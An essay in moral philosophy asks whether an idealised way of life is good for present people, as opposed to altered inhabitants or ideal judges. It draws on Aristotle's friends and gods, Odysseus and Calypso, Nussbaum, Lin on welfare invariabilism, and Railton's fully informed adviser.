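# For whom is an idealised state good? Ideal judges, changed inhabitants and present people

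## What it means to ask whom an ideal is good for

Many accounts of the best life begin from a being unlike any actual person. Some philosophers have asked what a god enjoys, others what a person would want if they knew everything relevant to their choice, and others how people with far greater abilities would live. They then recommend that way of living to people who are nothing like that being, or use it to measure how well those people are doing. Here, an "idealised condition" means any way of living radically unlike ours that someone presents as best. The subject belongs mainly to the theory of welfare, the part of moral philosophy about what makes a life go well for whoever lives it.

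Suppose a reformer describes a settlement where nobody sleeps, nobody cares more for one person than for another, and everyone spends all their time on mathematics. She presents it as the ideal for human beings. A visitor objects that he would be exhausted and lonely within a week, and that he doesn't much like mathematics. The reformer answers that the inhabitants will thrive because, unlike him, they will need no sleep, feel no special pull towards a friend or a child, and love proofs. The visitor can believe this and still wonder what their thriving has to do with him.

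Her answer is an instance of the adaptation claim: someone will shape the inhabitants so that the condition suits them. His doubt raises the fit problem, which is whether a condition that is best for an idealised or altered being is thereby good for anyone else, above all for people as they now are. ("Fit problem" is only a descriptive label, not an established term.)

### Good, and good for someone

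Philosophers use "well-being" and "welfare" for what is ultimately good for a person, as opposed to what is merely useful to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* distinguishes this from other kinds of value using the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but isn't good for the painting. Giving money to a charity may be morally good and good for the people who receive it, but whether it is good for the giver is a separate question.

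Raibley (2013), in *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, extends the contrast to whole lives. A life can be virtuous, or have a kind of dark beauty, without going well for the person who lives it. It can also be enviable without going well, because people care about things other than welfare and envy those who have them. So the visitor's admiration for the settlement, or envy of its residents' theorems, wouldn't settle whether living there would be good for him. Some recommendations don't aim at his welfare at all. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) points out, an excellent life may require a person to sacrifice some of his own well-being for other people or other goods.

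Some things may be good without being good for anybody. Rowland (2016) suggests some examples in *Reasons as the Unity among the Varieties of Goodness*. The goodness of a friendship seems to go beyond what it does for each of the friends, and it seems plainly good that the Nazis lost the war. Some perfectionists add great works of art and science, which they value beyond any effect on human lives. If they are right, the reformer can fall back on the claim that the settlement's mathematics would be a good thing for the world to contain, but she is then no longer claiming that the settlement is good for the visitor.

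In *On Having a Good*, Christine Korsgaard (2014) argues that "good for" comes first and that everything good is good for someone. She considers an obvious counterexample. A world full of happy people and animals seems better than a world full of miserable ones, even if the two populations have no members in common and so there is no one for whom it is better. Cases like this can lead people to believe in impersonal goods, and to think that a thing is good for you when you "have" such a good. Korsgaard replies that nobody can say what this having consists of. Happiness, unlike a field, does not exist before it belongs to someone. On Korsgaard's view, the reformer must therefore say whom her ideal is good for.

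G. E. Moore defended the older, opposite view in 1903, arguing that "my own good" makes no sense as a separate notion. If I call pleasure good for me, I can mean only that the pleasure I get is good, or that my getting it is good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on well-being, Moore assumed what he set out to prove, that plain "good" suffices for every evaluative judgement. The dispute continues. Hurka (2021), in *Against ‘Good For’/‘Well-Being’, for ‘Simply Good’*, contends that every useful concept of "good for" is either merely descriptive or reducible to "simply good". If Hurka is right, a weaker form of the fit problem remains. One could still ask whose life would contain the good, but it would be less clear why the visitor should mind if the answer were "someone else's".

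### What makes a life go well

Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, and many count only the desires the person would have if fully informed. Objective list theorists hold that goods such as knowledge and friendship benefit people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Aristotelian perfectionists trace such goods to a single source, the development of the capacities central to human nature. Raibley argues that people do well by knowingly realising the things they stably care about and identify with.

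The reformer's job is much easier on some of these theories than on others. On hedonism, the reformer has to show only that the residents enjoy themselves. On a desire theory, the reformer has to show that they get what they want, which can be arranged by changing either what they get or what they want. Raibley counts this against desire theories, since people would count as better off if they cultivated desires for things they already have. He thinks values are harder to manipulate, because people can't easily alter what they really care about. That may be true of people trying to change themselves, but it is not much of an obstacle to a reformer who chooses the residents' values from the start.

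On an objective list, contentment doesn't close the matter. Residents who care for everyone equally may have no friends in the ordinary sense, and if friendship is on the list they lack something good for them however little they miss it. Perfectionists can go further, since they hold that some ways of living are not valuable for human beings even when people embrace them fully. But the reformer has a reply to the perfectionist. If she alters the residents deeply enough, human nature is no longer the nature they have to develop, and it becomes unclear why it should set the standard for them. (It also becomes unclear in what sense she is still offering an ideal for human beings.)

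### The present person, the adviser and the inhabitant

People consult an idealised being about a real person's good because the person's actual preferences can fail to show what is good for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on well-being gives the case of an orphan who has trained as a monk from his earliest years and has lived a very sheltered life. He may now stay a monk, or leave to work as a cook or a gardener at a grange. He has no conception of either job, so he stays. Yet his life might have gone better for him outside, and his actual preferences are no guide to whether it would.

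The story involves three parties. The young monk is the present person, someone as he is before any idealisation or change. A version of him who knew what cooking and gardening were like would be an ideal adviser. On some theories, the wishes of such an improved version of a person fix what is good for that person (Peter Railton's fully informed adviser is the best-known example). The man who would get up each morning and cook is the inhabitant, the being who actually lives in the recommended condition. The three are very similar here. The cook would be the same man a year or two later, with the monk's memories and most of his tastes, so it seems natural to let the adviser's wishes settle what is good for both.

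In the settlement they are very different. An adviser doesn't live anywhere but only has wishes, and its wish to live among mathematicians itself would be different from a wish that the sleepy, sociable visitor should go. An adviser's wish also doesn't automatically benefit anyone. On a strict desire theory, as the same entry notes, giving someone a thing he would want only if he were better informed does him no good now, because it satisfies no desire he has.

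Many philosophers accept a "resonance constraint", on which something can make a person better off only if that person has some favourable attitude towards it, or would have one under certain conditions, such as being rational or informed. If those conditions can include any alteration to the person, the residents' love of proofs counts as an attitude the visitor would have, and the constraint rules out almost nothing, since presumably anyone could be altered to like anything. But if only a person's present attitudes count, the monk cannot be mistaken about the grange. A defensible version must allow some alterations but not all, and whether the settlement satisfies the constraint depends on which ones it allows.

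### Four numbers

Invented figures make the reformer's argument easier to check. They measure everyone's welfare on one scale, where higher is better and 0 marks a life neither worth living nor worse than no life.

| | Ordinary life | Idealised condition |
|---|---|---|
| Present person, unaltered | 6 | 2 |
| Adapted being | 1 | 9 |

If someone moves the visitor into the settlement as he is, he falls from 6 points to 2. This loss is real, but it refutes only a proposal to move people unchanged, which the reformer has not made.

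The adapted being does far better in the settlement (9) than it would in an ordinary town (1), where it would have to put up with small talk and other people's sleep schedules. So the condition fits the being, which is all the adaptation claim establishes. The top row shows just as well that ordinary life fits the present person, and neither fact shows which surroundings to prefer.

The reformer usually needs the comparison of 9 with 6, because she is offering the settlement to people who now live at 6 as an improvement for them. Unlike the comparisons within a row, this one changes both the being and the condition. It shows a gain for the visitor only if the adapted being is the visitor, in whatever sense matters for his own good. The adaptation claim doesn't establish that they are the same being in that sense. If anything, the reformer makes this more doubtful the more she stresses how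 different the residents will be.

Comparing 9 with 6 also assumes that both are on the same scale. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers of welfare hold that a single theory covers every individual whose life can go well or badly. Some disagree, and would use separate theories for adults and children, or for humans and other animals. If adapted beings need their own theory, 9 and 6 may be in different units. The comparisons within each row would still hold, since each concerns the same being.

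Even on a sound scale, ranking one life above another doesn't show that the better life would benefit a particular person. Philosophers sometimes test hedonism by asking the reader to imagine a soul in heaven choosing between a fulfilling human life of eighty years and an oyster's faintly pleasant life of any length. The soul has no life yet, so it can simply take the better one, and it might well choose a life rated 9 over one rated 6. But the visitor is already living a life rated 6, and he wants to know whether he would still exist to live the one rated 9.

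### Being the same person, and being connected to a later one

In philosophy, "personal identity" usually means numerical identity, which is being the same individual at different times. Identical twins may be alike in every respect, but they are still two people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* sets out the psychological account, on which a later person is the same as an earlier one if and only if the two are uniquely psychologically continuous. Continuity is a chain of strong psychological connections, which include memories, intentions, beliefs, desires and perhaps character traits.

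Thomas Reid's eighteenth-century example shows how continuity differs from connectedness. A brave officer remembers stealing fruit as a boy. As an old general, he remembers capturing an enemy standard when he was an officer, but has forgotten stealing the fruit. The general has a direct memory connection to the officer, and the officer to the boy, so the general is continuous with the boy despite having no direct connection to him. Unlike continuity, which either holds or fails, connectedness comes in degrees.

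Derek Parfit used another case to argue that identity isn't what matters in our concern for the future. A surgeon transplants half of a woman's brain into each of her two sisters, and both wake up psychologically continuous with her. She can't be identical with two separate people, and picking one would be arbitrary, so she is neither. Yet if both sisters faced a painful dental operation, it would seem reasonable for her to dread each operation as she would dread her own. Parfit concluded that psychological continuity and connectedness matter, and left open how much weight each should have. Those who think that a person is fundamentally a living organism have a different account of survival, but they tend to agree that the psychological relations matter more for self-concern. So the reformer can't settle the question by pointing out that the visitor's body will still be alive.

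Suppose she alters him slowly over thirty years, without ever breaking the chain, so that by the end he remembers little of his old life and shares almost none of its aims. If continuity is what matters, the 9 is his. This view has some plausibility, because people often change their characters on purpose without thinking they have lost their stake in the future. If connectedness is what matters, his self-interested concern should shrink as the connections do. As a crude illustration, let concern be proportional to c, the share of connections that survive, and assume that a visitor who stays at home keeps all of his. The settlement is then worth 9c to him and staying is worth 6, so the settlement is better for him only if c is above two thirds. Ordinary ageing also loosens connections, which makes the threshold somewhat lower.

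The number of links the reformer must cut depends on the change. Removing the need for sleep might leave a person's memories and loyalties almost whole, but removing any preference for one's own child over a stranger's would not. Where an idealised condition clashes with what people most care about, the alterations that raise the fit also lower c, so the inhabitant's score can rise while the claim that it belongs to the visitor weakens.

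A person may also expect to be continuous with his later self and still refuse to defer to him. Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman, due to inherit great estates, who intends to give the land to the peasants but expects to lose his socialist ideals with age. He signs a document that only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it, whatever he later asks. He is sure that his older self will sincerely approve of keeping the land, but he has decided beforehand that this approval shouldn't count.

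### Replacing people

The last possibility is that no relevant relation holds. Suppose a hundred people live at welfare level 6. They die naturally, without successors of their own, and the reformer fills their valley with a hundred newly made residents at level 9. Total welfare rises from 600 to 900. Anyone who thinks more welfare makes the world better can call this an improvement, and may be right, but none of the first hundred is better off for it. They would have been worse off if the reformer had cut their lives short to make room.

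Korsgaard's view still leaves some room to call this a benefit. In discussing the non-identity problem, the difficulty of saying that a choice benefits or harms someone who would not have existed without it, Korsgaard argues that it isn't always right to pick out the beneficiaries of an action by their genetic identities. Perhaps the reformer could name "the people of the valley" as her beneficiary, whoever they turn out to be, or name humanity. Philosophers have begun to discuss whether it makes sense to say that a group has well-being, and it may. But a group can do better even if none of its earlier members gains anything, so anyone who promises a benefit to humanity still has to explain what, if anything, the proposal does for the people living at 6.

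## Aristotle on wishing a friend to become a god

In his *Nicomachean Ethics*, from the fourth century BC, Aristotle holds that a friend wishes you good things for your own sake. This makes friendship a useful test for an idealised condition. A reformer may care mostly about what the world will contain, but a friend who recommends a way of life to you has to mean that it would be good for you. Aristotle denies that people should wish their friends to become gods, even though his gods have the best life there is.

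### Two passages about gods

Aristotle raises the question in Book VIII, while discussing friendships between unequals. He thinks friendship can survive a good deal of inequality, as between father and son, though nobody can say exactly how much. A large enough gap in goodness or fortune ends it, and no gap is larger than the one between a man and a god. He therefore asks whether friends really wish each other the very highest goods, such as becoming gods. If the wish came true, the person who made it would lose a friend, and friends are good things to have. His answer, in the translation used in *Selections from Aristotle’s Nicomachean Ethics*, is that the friend must "remain such as he now is". One wishes him the greatest good he is capable of as a man, though perhaps not all of it, since each man wishes good most of all to himself.

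The condition that the friend remain such as he now is must justify this answer, because the loss of the friendship can't. That loss falls on the person wishing, and someone who holds back a wish to avoid it isn't wishing for the other's sake. Parents can sincerely hope that their daughter gets the job overseas, although they will seldom see her. Likewise, if becoming a god were simply the best thing that could happen to a man, a good friend would wish it for him and accept the loss.

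The other passage, in Book 9 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, concerns what people wish for themselves. Aristotle remarks that no one would choose to have everything good on condition of becoming someone else, and he notes that God already has the whole good. Presumably he means that God's having it doesn't benefit me, and that I still wouldn't benefit if such a being took my place.

Aristotle calls a friend a second self, so it is reasonable to read the passages together:

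1. To wish a friend well is to wish him good things for his own sake.
2. A good thing benefits him only if he is still there to have it.
3. A man who became a god would not remain such as he now is.
4. So to wish that he become a god is not to wish him well.
5. The most a friend can wish him is the best life open to a human being.

The argument has a gap, because its second step is about whether the friend still exists and its third is about whether he is still the same sort of thing. One way to close the gap, the survival ground, is to hold that a human being who stopped being human would stop existing, so nobody would be left to enjoy the divine goods. The other way, the kind ground, is to give up the second step and hold that a god's goods are not goods for a human being, whether or not he survives. Aristotle's phrase "becoming some one else" in Book IX fits the survival ground better,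 while "as man he is capable" in Book VIII sounds more like the kind ground.

The difference matters because one ground can apply where the other doesn't. Suppose the gods give a man their own circumstances, with endless contemplation and no company, but leave him human. He survives, so the survival ground doesn't apply, but the kind ground explains why he is wretched. Now suppose he becomes a god and survives the change, as Heracles does in the myths when he joins the Olympians. The survival ground still doesn't apply. The kind ground is also open to challenge, because he is no longer human and the reformer's reply about her altered residents applies equally to him.

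So the kind ground alone counts only against giving a god's life to an unaltered man. The survival ground does defeat the adaptation claim, but it needs a strong premise, that nothing can stop being human and still exist. Someone who thinks a person is fundamentally a human organism may accept this premise, but someone who thinks psychological continuity is enough for survival will reject it, provided the change preserves that continuity.

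### Living by what is divine in us

Just after his remark about becoming someone else, Aristotle says that a man's reason seems to be his self, or at least to be it more truly than any other faculty is. If I am my reason, a being that did nothing but think might still be me.

Aristotle takes this up in Book X, in passages that Houston (2020) quotes at length in *Divinity, Noēsis, and Aristotelian Friendship*. Aristotle rejects the advice that human beings should think human thoughts. He says they should become like the immortals so far as possible and live by the highest thing in them, the intellect (*nous*). Its activity is contemplation (*theōria*), which Houston explains as dwelling with appreciation on eternal truths one already knows. Aristotle describes a life of contemplation as higher than the human plane, since a man lives it only insofar as he has something divine in him. Yet a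 few lines later he says it would be strange to choose the life of something else instead of one's own. He keeps the principle of Book IX but draws nearly opposite advice from it, because he now identifies the man with his intellect.

The gods of Book X are also solitary. Aristotle finds it comic to imagine them making contracts and returning deposits, and he asks to whom they could be generous. Anyone who followed his advice fully would seem to be aiming at a life that could not include the friend who wished him well.

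Houston describes three ways scholars have dealt with this. Thomas Nagel thinks Aristotle never decided whether happiness includes the whole range of human activity or only the activity of the intellect. Other interpreters hold that Book X replaces the earlier account, and that a human being can flourish alone. Houston objects that the book ends by turning to constitutions and the best form of government, which would be odd if Aristotle had just concluded that people don't need each other. Amélie Rorty tries to reconcile the two lives by arguing that one can contemplate human life itself, since Aristotle considers the human species and its form of life eternal. Houston replies that this changes the subject, because a politician deciding when to go to war isn't contemplating the species, and Aristotle says that such business gets in the way of contemplation.

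Houston's own solution depends on the difference between resembling a god and being one. In Aristotle's cosmos, everything imitates the unmoved mover as far as its nature allows. The unmoved mover is an eternal mind whose only activity is thought. Plants and animals imitate it by reproducing, which gives them a part in an unending series. Human beings imitate it by contemplating, but only now and then, because they have bodily needs. Houston adds that they imitate it in the best kind of friendship too, where each friend becomes aware of himself through another mind, rather as the divine mind thinks about itself.

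On this reading, the wish for a friend and the advice of Book X are compatible, since both stop at the limits of human nature. The limit has good textual support. Aristotle repeatedly writes "so far as is possible", and says human lives are happy to the extent that they contain a likeness of divine activity. The comparison of friendship to divine self-knowledge is more speculative, and Houston admits being unsure what Aristotle meant by thought thinking about itself. A harder problem is that "so far as is possible" sets a firm limit only if human nature is fixed. If someone could remove the need for food and sleep, people could contemplate far more, and a man who really was his intellect would have strong reason to want that.

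### Odysseus and Calypso

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus refuses an offer of immortality. In the poem's opening lines, as translated in *The mind of Odysseus in the Homeric Odyssey*, the nymph Calypso detains him on her island while he longs for his homecoming and his wife. She wants him to stay as her immortal husband and ruler of her household. Odysseus concedes that Penelope, a mortal, can't match a goddess in beauty, but he asks to go home anyway.

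Calypso's offer is in one way a cleaner test than Aristotle's case, because it seems to leave Odysseus the same person, with his memories and loyalties, and to remove only ageing and death. He therefore has no reason to refuse on the ground that he would not survive the change. If he is right to refuse, it must be because of what his life would contain.

The simplest explanation for Odysseus's refusal of Calypso's offer of immortality is that his family is in Ithaca. *Political Theory on Death and Dying* attributes the choice largely to his strong love of his own. But that reason would no longer apply if Calypso offered to make Penelope and their son immortal too and bring them to the island. In her essay "Transcending Humanity", the philosopher Martha Nussbaum thinks his family is only part of the explanation, because much of what human beings value depends on their limits.

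She argues for this general claim in *The Therapy of Desire*, a book on Hellenistic philosophy. According to Fischer (1999), in *Contribution on Martha Nussbaum's The Therapy of Desire*, she holds that courage as we know it is a way of acting in the face of death. Moderation is the management of appetite by a being whom excess can make ill and eventually kill. Justice and generosity concern the sharing of things like food that people need to stay alive. If children could survive without parents, and citizens without a city, human relationships would come to have the "optional, playful character" of relations among Homer's gods. And people pursue many of their projects with such intensity only because they know that they can't take them up indefinitely many times, so achievement would suffer as well. (This is a different worry from Bernard Williams's, that a life without end would become tedious.)

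Love also depends on risk because, according to Nussbaum, the willingness to love someone despite love's instability has a beauty that a completely trustworthy love lacks (quoted in First Things' *Moral Luck and the Fragility of the Good Life*). On this view, Calypso could bring Odysseus's whole family to the island and still not give him the marriage he wants.

Nussbaum still defends a kind of transcendence, which *Judaism and Theology in Martha Nussbaum's Ethics* (2003) describes as internal and always rooted in the human context. Odysseus could rise well above his ordinary self by becoming a braver man or a more perceptive husband, but he couldn't perfect his courage by moving to a life in which nothing threatens him. This is close to Aristotle's position as Houston reads it, but Nussbaum regards human limits as part of what makes human goods good, while Houston's Aristotle regards them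 mainly as setting how far a human being can improve.

Fischer doubts that immortal people would have unrecognisable values. They could still show courage in the face of horrible pain, disfigurement or separation from those they love. Children would still need parents to protect them from injury, even if nothing could kill them. A failed marriage might matter more, since the suffering could last indefinitely. Fischer also imagines an immortal philosopher who is still trying to get papers into a leading journal and could face endless rejections.

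Fischer's examples are convincing about people who can't die but can still get hurt, but they don't apply to a being who can't get hurt either. In the passage in First Things, Nussbaum says that courage requires a risk of death "or of serious damage", which already allows for most of Fischer's cases. If Calypso's gift was only deathlessness, Odysseus would have kept a good part of what Nussbaum values, whereas Aristotle's god, which has no body and needs nothing, would have none of it.

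A defender of the gods can also grant that they lack courage but claim that they have other goods. Fischer quotes Nussbaum as saying that removing all finitude would bring about "the death of value as we know it", which leaves open whether there is value that we don't know. Perhaps completely trustworthy love has a beauty that risky love lacks, or uninterrupted understanding is worth more than anything a tired and hungry person can manage. Nussbaum's argument shows that Odysseus would give up real goods, which is enough to make his refusal reasonable. It doesn't show that he would end up with less, because that would require some way of comparing human goods with divine ones.

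### One theory of welfare or several

Whether that is possible depends on whether one theory of welfare holds for every kind of being. Eden Lin, in *Welfare Invariabilism* (2018), calls the view that it does "invariabilism" and its denial "variabilism". Invariabilists think that the same things are good or bad in themselves for every being, and that the same method determines how much each contributes to welfare. They can still accept that different ways of life suit different beings. If pleasure is the only basic good, for example, a pig and a philosopher will get it from different things.

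Lin argues that the great differences between beings with a welfare don't support variabilism, even though they make it seem the natural view. Frugé, in *Structuring Wellbeing*, reports two main arguments against variabilism: a single theory is simpler than several, and nobody has a good explanation of why the list should change from one kind of being to another.

Lin, in *Sophisticated Theories of Welfare*, adds an argument about babies. Some theories make welfare depend on sophisticated mental capacities, which newborns lack, so no such theory is true of newborns. If one were nevertheless true of adults, a contented child's welfare could drop from, say, 8 to 0 on the day he acquired the relevant capacity, even though nothing else in his life had got worse. Lin finds this implausible and concludes that a simple theory holds for adults too. The argument is strongest when a different theory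 comes to apply to the same individual, and weaker for dogs and gods that never turn into each other. But a man who becomes a god does change in this way, and he gains capacities as he does so.

Dale Dorsey is a variabilist. As Frugé describes his view, what is good for a being must fit it, and the relation of fit differs between beings who can value things and those who can't, such as infants. Frugé objects that this leaves it mysterious what determines which relation applies to infants.

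Frugé's own view lies between Dorsey's and Lin's. On this view, a thing is good for a subject because that subject values it. This explanation is the same for everyone, but the list of goods varies because different subjects value different things. A pet called Fluffy can value having enough to eat but not free jazz, whereas the saxophonist Ornette Coleman could value both. Frugé thinks that babies already value comfort in a minimal way, and accepts that welfare can change radically as valuing becomes more complex, because someone who wants to know or to love can be harmed and helped in more ways. This answers Lin's demand for an explanation fairly well. Frugé mostly accepts the sudden drop that Lin finds incredible, and the two seem to have different intuitions about it.

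Aristotle's position has a similar structure but appeals to nature instead of valuing. He says that what belongs to each kind of creature by nature is best for it, so the same rule gives different goods for men and gods. Modern perfectionists who follow him need to explain which properties are central to human nature, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes doubts about whether any account both gives plausible results and explains much.

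The gods' lack of any need for friends needn't count in favour of variabilism, as a distinction from Fletcher (2009), *Rejecting Well-Being Invariabilism*, shows. Fletcher rejects "invariabilism", but he uses the word for a different thesis, that whatever is good in itself for someone in one context is good in every context. One of his examples is a miserable prisoner who learns, shortly before dying, that gorillas can't swim, and who seems no better off for knowing it. One can agree with Fletcher and still hold a single theory for all beings by attaching conditions to the goods. Friendship might benefit any being that is not self-sufficient. The same rule would then cover both the man and the god, and a friendless god would miss nothing.

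If Lin is right, one can in principle compare a man's life with a god's directly. If the single theory of welfare is hedonism, the god's life is better, because the god is always blissful and the man only sometimes is. If the theory is a list that counts friendship and courage as good for any being, the god does worse on those and better on knowledge, and the result depends on the weights. On either theory, Aristotle can no longer object that divine goods are the wrong sort of goods for a human. If the god's life is better and the man would survive the change, his friend should presumably wish it for him. To resist this conclusion, Aristotle would have to show that the man would not survive.

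If the list varies with the kind of being, the two lives may be in different units, like the 9 and the 6 in the settlement. We could try to compare them by measuring each life against the best that its kind can reach. Suppose a man reaches 60 out of 80, or 75 per cent, and a god reaches 900 out of 1,000, or 90 per cent. The god is better off on this measure, but an oyster at 95 per cent of the best oyster life is better off than both, which few people would accept. Frugé's view doesn't obviously supply a common unit either. It implies that divine goods would be good for the new god if he valued them, and whoever made him a god could presumably make him value them. Without a common unit, the friend might do well by human standards before the change and by divine standards after it, with no fact about whether he had gained. That would be some reason not to wish the change for him, but it wouldn't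 support calling the change a loss.

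## Railton's fully informed adviser

A friend who wishes you well may misjudge what would be good for you. Some modern philosophers instead make the judge an improved version of the person himself. On these full-information accounts, a person's good is what he would want, for himself or for his actual self, if he had full information and reasoned well. Many objections to these accounts arise because someone who knew everything relevant to his choices could be very unlike the person he started as. The judge's standard might then be alien to that person, even though the judge is a version of him.

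### From Sidgwick to Brandt

Information often seems to improve what people want. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, describes someone who wants to drink from a glass until they learn that it holds poison instead of water. Similarly, someone who wants to see a man hanged stops wanting it when they learn that he is the defence attorney, not the accused.

In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick used this thought to define a person's good on the whole as, roughly, what the person would now want if they accurately foresaw where every course open to them would lead and could adequately imagine the results. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, also credits John Stuart Mill, who ranked two options by the preferences of competent judges acquainted with both. Richard Brandt, John Rawls and many others later developed or endorsed similar accounts.

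Brandt's version, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), concerns the desires a person would keep or acquire after confronting the relevant facts vividly and repeatedly. Murphy (1999) notes that Sidgwick required perfect information, whereas Brandt required only established facts. Brandt's condition is easier to apply, but it makes a person's good depend on what his contemporaries happen to know, and Loeb objects to theories with this consequence. In 1840 many doctors blamed cholera on foul air, so an adviser limited to the established facts would have had little reason to warn a Londoner off a contaminated pump, even though the water was bad for him.

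### The conditional fallacy

On the simplest version of the account, a thing is good for a person if and only if he would want it for himself if he were fully informed. Suppose a man wants to see a film this evening but doesn't know when it starts. Looking up the cinema times would be good for him. But his fully informed self would already know the times, so he wouldn't want to look them up. The simple account therefore wrongly implies that looking them up isn't good for the man.

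Philosophers call this mistake the conditional fallacy. People commit it when they define a thing by what would be true under some condition, but meeting that condition would change the thing. Here the condition is full information, which removes the ignorance that made the cinema listings useful.

The simple account also makes the opposite mistake of counting things as good for a person when they suit only his informed self. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, imagines an uneducated labourer whose fully informed self has learned mathematics and experienced the joy of proving complicated theorems. This self may want a hard problem to work on, but that desire has little bearing on what would make a good life for the labourer. The reformer makes much the same inference if she concludes that the visitor should have something because her mathematicians love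 it.

### Railton's repair

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, keeps the fully informed self but gives him a different task. He starts with an actual person, A, and imagines giving him unlimited powers of thought and imagination, together with complete knowledge of his own body, mind, history and circumstances. The result is A+, who also makes no mistakes in choosing means to his ends. Railton then defines A's good by what A+ would want for A:

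*X is good for A if and only if A+ would want A, as A actually is, to want X.*

A+ forms this wish by considering what he would want to want if he found himself in A's condition and circumstances. This deals with the cinema case. Railton points out that A+ wants no more information for himself, since he has all there is, but could still want to want more if he were in A's place. (The formula has to exclude cases in which the wanting does the good and the thing wanted does none. A man might grow healthier by wanting to win a marathon, even if winning it would do nothing for him.)

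Railton's main example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country. He wants to settle his stomach and craves something familiar, a tall glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated, which tourists often can't tell from how they feel. Lonnie-Plus, his fully informed self, knows this. He also knows that milk is hard to digest and would make the dehydration worse, while plenty of clear fluids would soon help and would ease the homesickness too. And he knows exactly how distasteful Lonnie would find them. Given all this, he would want to want clear fluids if he were in Lonnie's place. So clear fluids are good for Lonnie, although he wants milk.

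Tad, another traveller in the same state, happens to want clear fluids and drinks them. He perks up while Lonnie stays listless. Railton uses the contrast to argue that facts about a person's good help to explain what happens to him. It also lets us check the adviser's advice, because Lonnie and Tad can tell for themselves which of them feels better. But that makes this an easy case for the theory. Lonnie already wants to recover, and Lonnie-Plus corrects only his choice of drink. An adviser who wanted him to give up his family for geometry would be harder to check.

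Railton also holds that clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about Lonnie and his situation, not because of Lonnie-Plus's wishes. These facts include his constitution, his present tastes, his ability to acquire certain new ones, and which drinks he can get. Railton compares a physicist who knows all the relevant laws and assigns a probability of one fifth to a certain rate of decay in a sample of uranium. She is right because the uranium has that probability, which doesn't depend on her confidence. On this view, A+'s wishes indicate what is good for A but don't make it good.

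This ties a person's good closely to what he is like. Railton accepts that some people may be made in such a way that they need rather unappetising things to flourish. Where such things are immoral or ugly, he would rather call them that than deny that they could be good for anyone. In a note he refines the definition so that something is good for A at a given time only if the facts that ground A's interest in it exist at that time. The visitor's good therefore depends on his present make-up, which does not include the love of proofs that the reformer could give him.

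She can still argue that his adviser would want him to want the alteration, because the relevant facts include his ability to acquire new tastes. If that ability covers only tastes he could develop through ordinary experience, her argument will often fail. If it covers any taste someone could install in him, present facts about him rule out almost no alterations, and the theory has the same weakness as a resonance constraint that allows them all.

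Lewis (2009), in *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, gives a formula that looks similar, on which a thing of the appropriate category is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. Lewis notes that this leaves open, among other questions, what valuing is, which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. His answers are close to Railton's, since he takes valuing to be wanting to want something, and ideal conditions to involve the fullest imaginative acquaintance with it. But his formula mentions only the people who do the valuing, whereas Railton's also mentions the person who benefits. If we would value a settlement of mathematicians under ideal conditions, then it is a value on Lewis's definition, but that doesn't settle whether it would be good for the visitor.

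### Could an adviser know enough?

Railton's formula separates the judge from the beneficiary, much as a doctor is separate from a patient. As with a doctor, we can ask both whether the adviser understands the person he advises and whether he has that person's interests at heart. The objections in this part concern only the adviser's understanding, and would arise even if he cared about nothing except the person he advises.

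A description of a life may not be enough to show what living it is like. Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), therefore considers an adviser who has lived every life open to the person. If he lives them in sequence and remembers each one, the earlier lives will distort his experience of the later ones. The young monk's contentment may depend on knowing nothing about life outside, and an adviser who had already worked at the grange couldn't share it. In another version, the adviser forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all his memories at the end. Sobel raises four objections to this adviser, three of them about information.

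One is that the adviser's preferences may conflict over time. After a life in the monastery he may think it best for the monk to stay, and after a life in the kitchen he may think it best for him to go. The obvious reply is to consult him only at the end, when he remembers everything, but his preferences could go on changing after that. A defender might combine the verdicts instead. Suppose the adviser ranks the monk's options differently at three times:

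| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier adviser | Monk | Cook | Gardener |
| Later adviser | Cook | Gardener | Monk |
| Latest adviser | Gardener | Monk | Cook |

Two of the three advisers prefer monk to cook, two prefer cook to gardener, and two prefer gardener to monk, so a majority vote produces no best life. Scoring the lives would avoid this cycle only if all three advisers used the same scale. The better reply is to accept that these lives have no ranking. Railton already allows that A+ may find several sets of wants equally appealing, so that a person has more than one best option. All three lives may still rank above a life in prison, as long as the advisers agree about that.

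Remembering so many lives raises two more problems. To judge a life as the person would experience it, the adviser has to take up that person's point of view, and some points of view exclude each other. He can't feel a believer's certainty and an atheist's certainty at once. A defender can reply that the adviser only has to remember each certainty. An adult can remember being terrified of the dark and give that terror proper weight when choosing a child's bedroom, without feeling it again. Such memories may be imperfect, but people compare jobs, cities and flavours of ice cream well enough with imperfect memories.

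The other problem is that someone who suddenly recovered the memories of thousands of lives might go mad. A defender can stipulate an adviser with a stronger mind, since the account never required him to have ordinary human limits. This seems a fair answer to a worry about information, but every power the defender adds makes the adviser less like the person he advises.

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, argues that no adviser could make some of the most important comparisons. People sometimes choose between a secular life and a religious one, or between developing their intellect and developing their empathy, and each option would make them a different person with different loves and hates. Norlin (1995), in a review of the paper, contrasts such choices with choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream. Eating liquorice doesn't change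 one's tastes, so one can try both and compare. But a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness each take a certain sort of person to appreciate fully. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that he had no personality left with which to prefer either.

Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is very hard to imagine, not that he is impossible. Norlin is right, but this is a weak defence of an account that relies on what this adviser would prefer. A better defence is that someone may be able to know how good or bad an experience is without having had it. A doctor can know that kidney stones hurt terribly without having had them. This defence works best for pain and worst for the choices Rosati has in mind, where the disagreement is partly about what to value.

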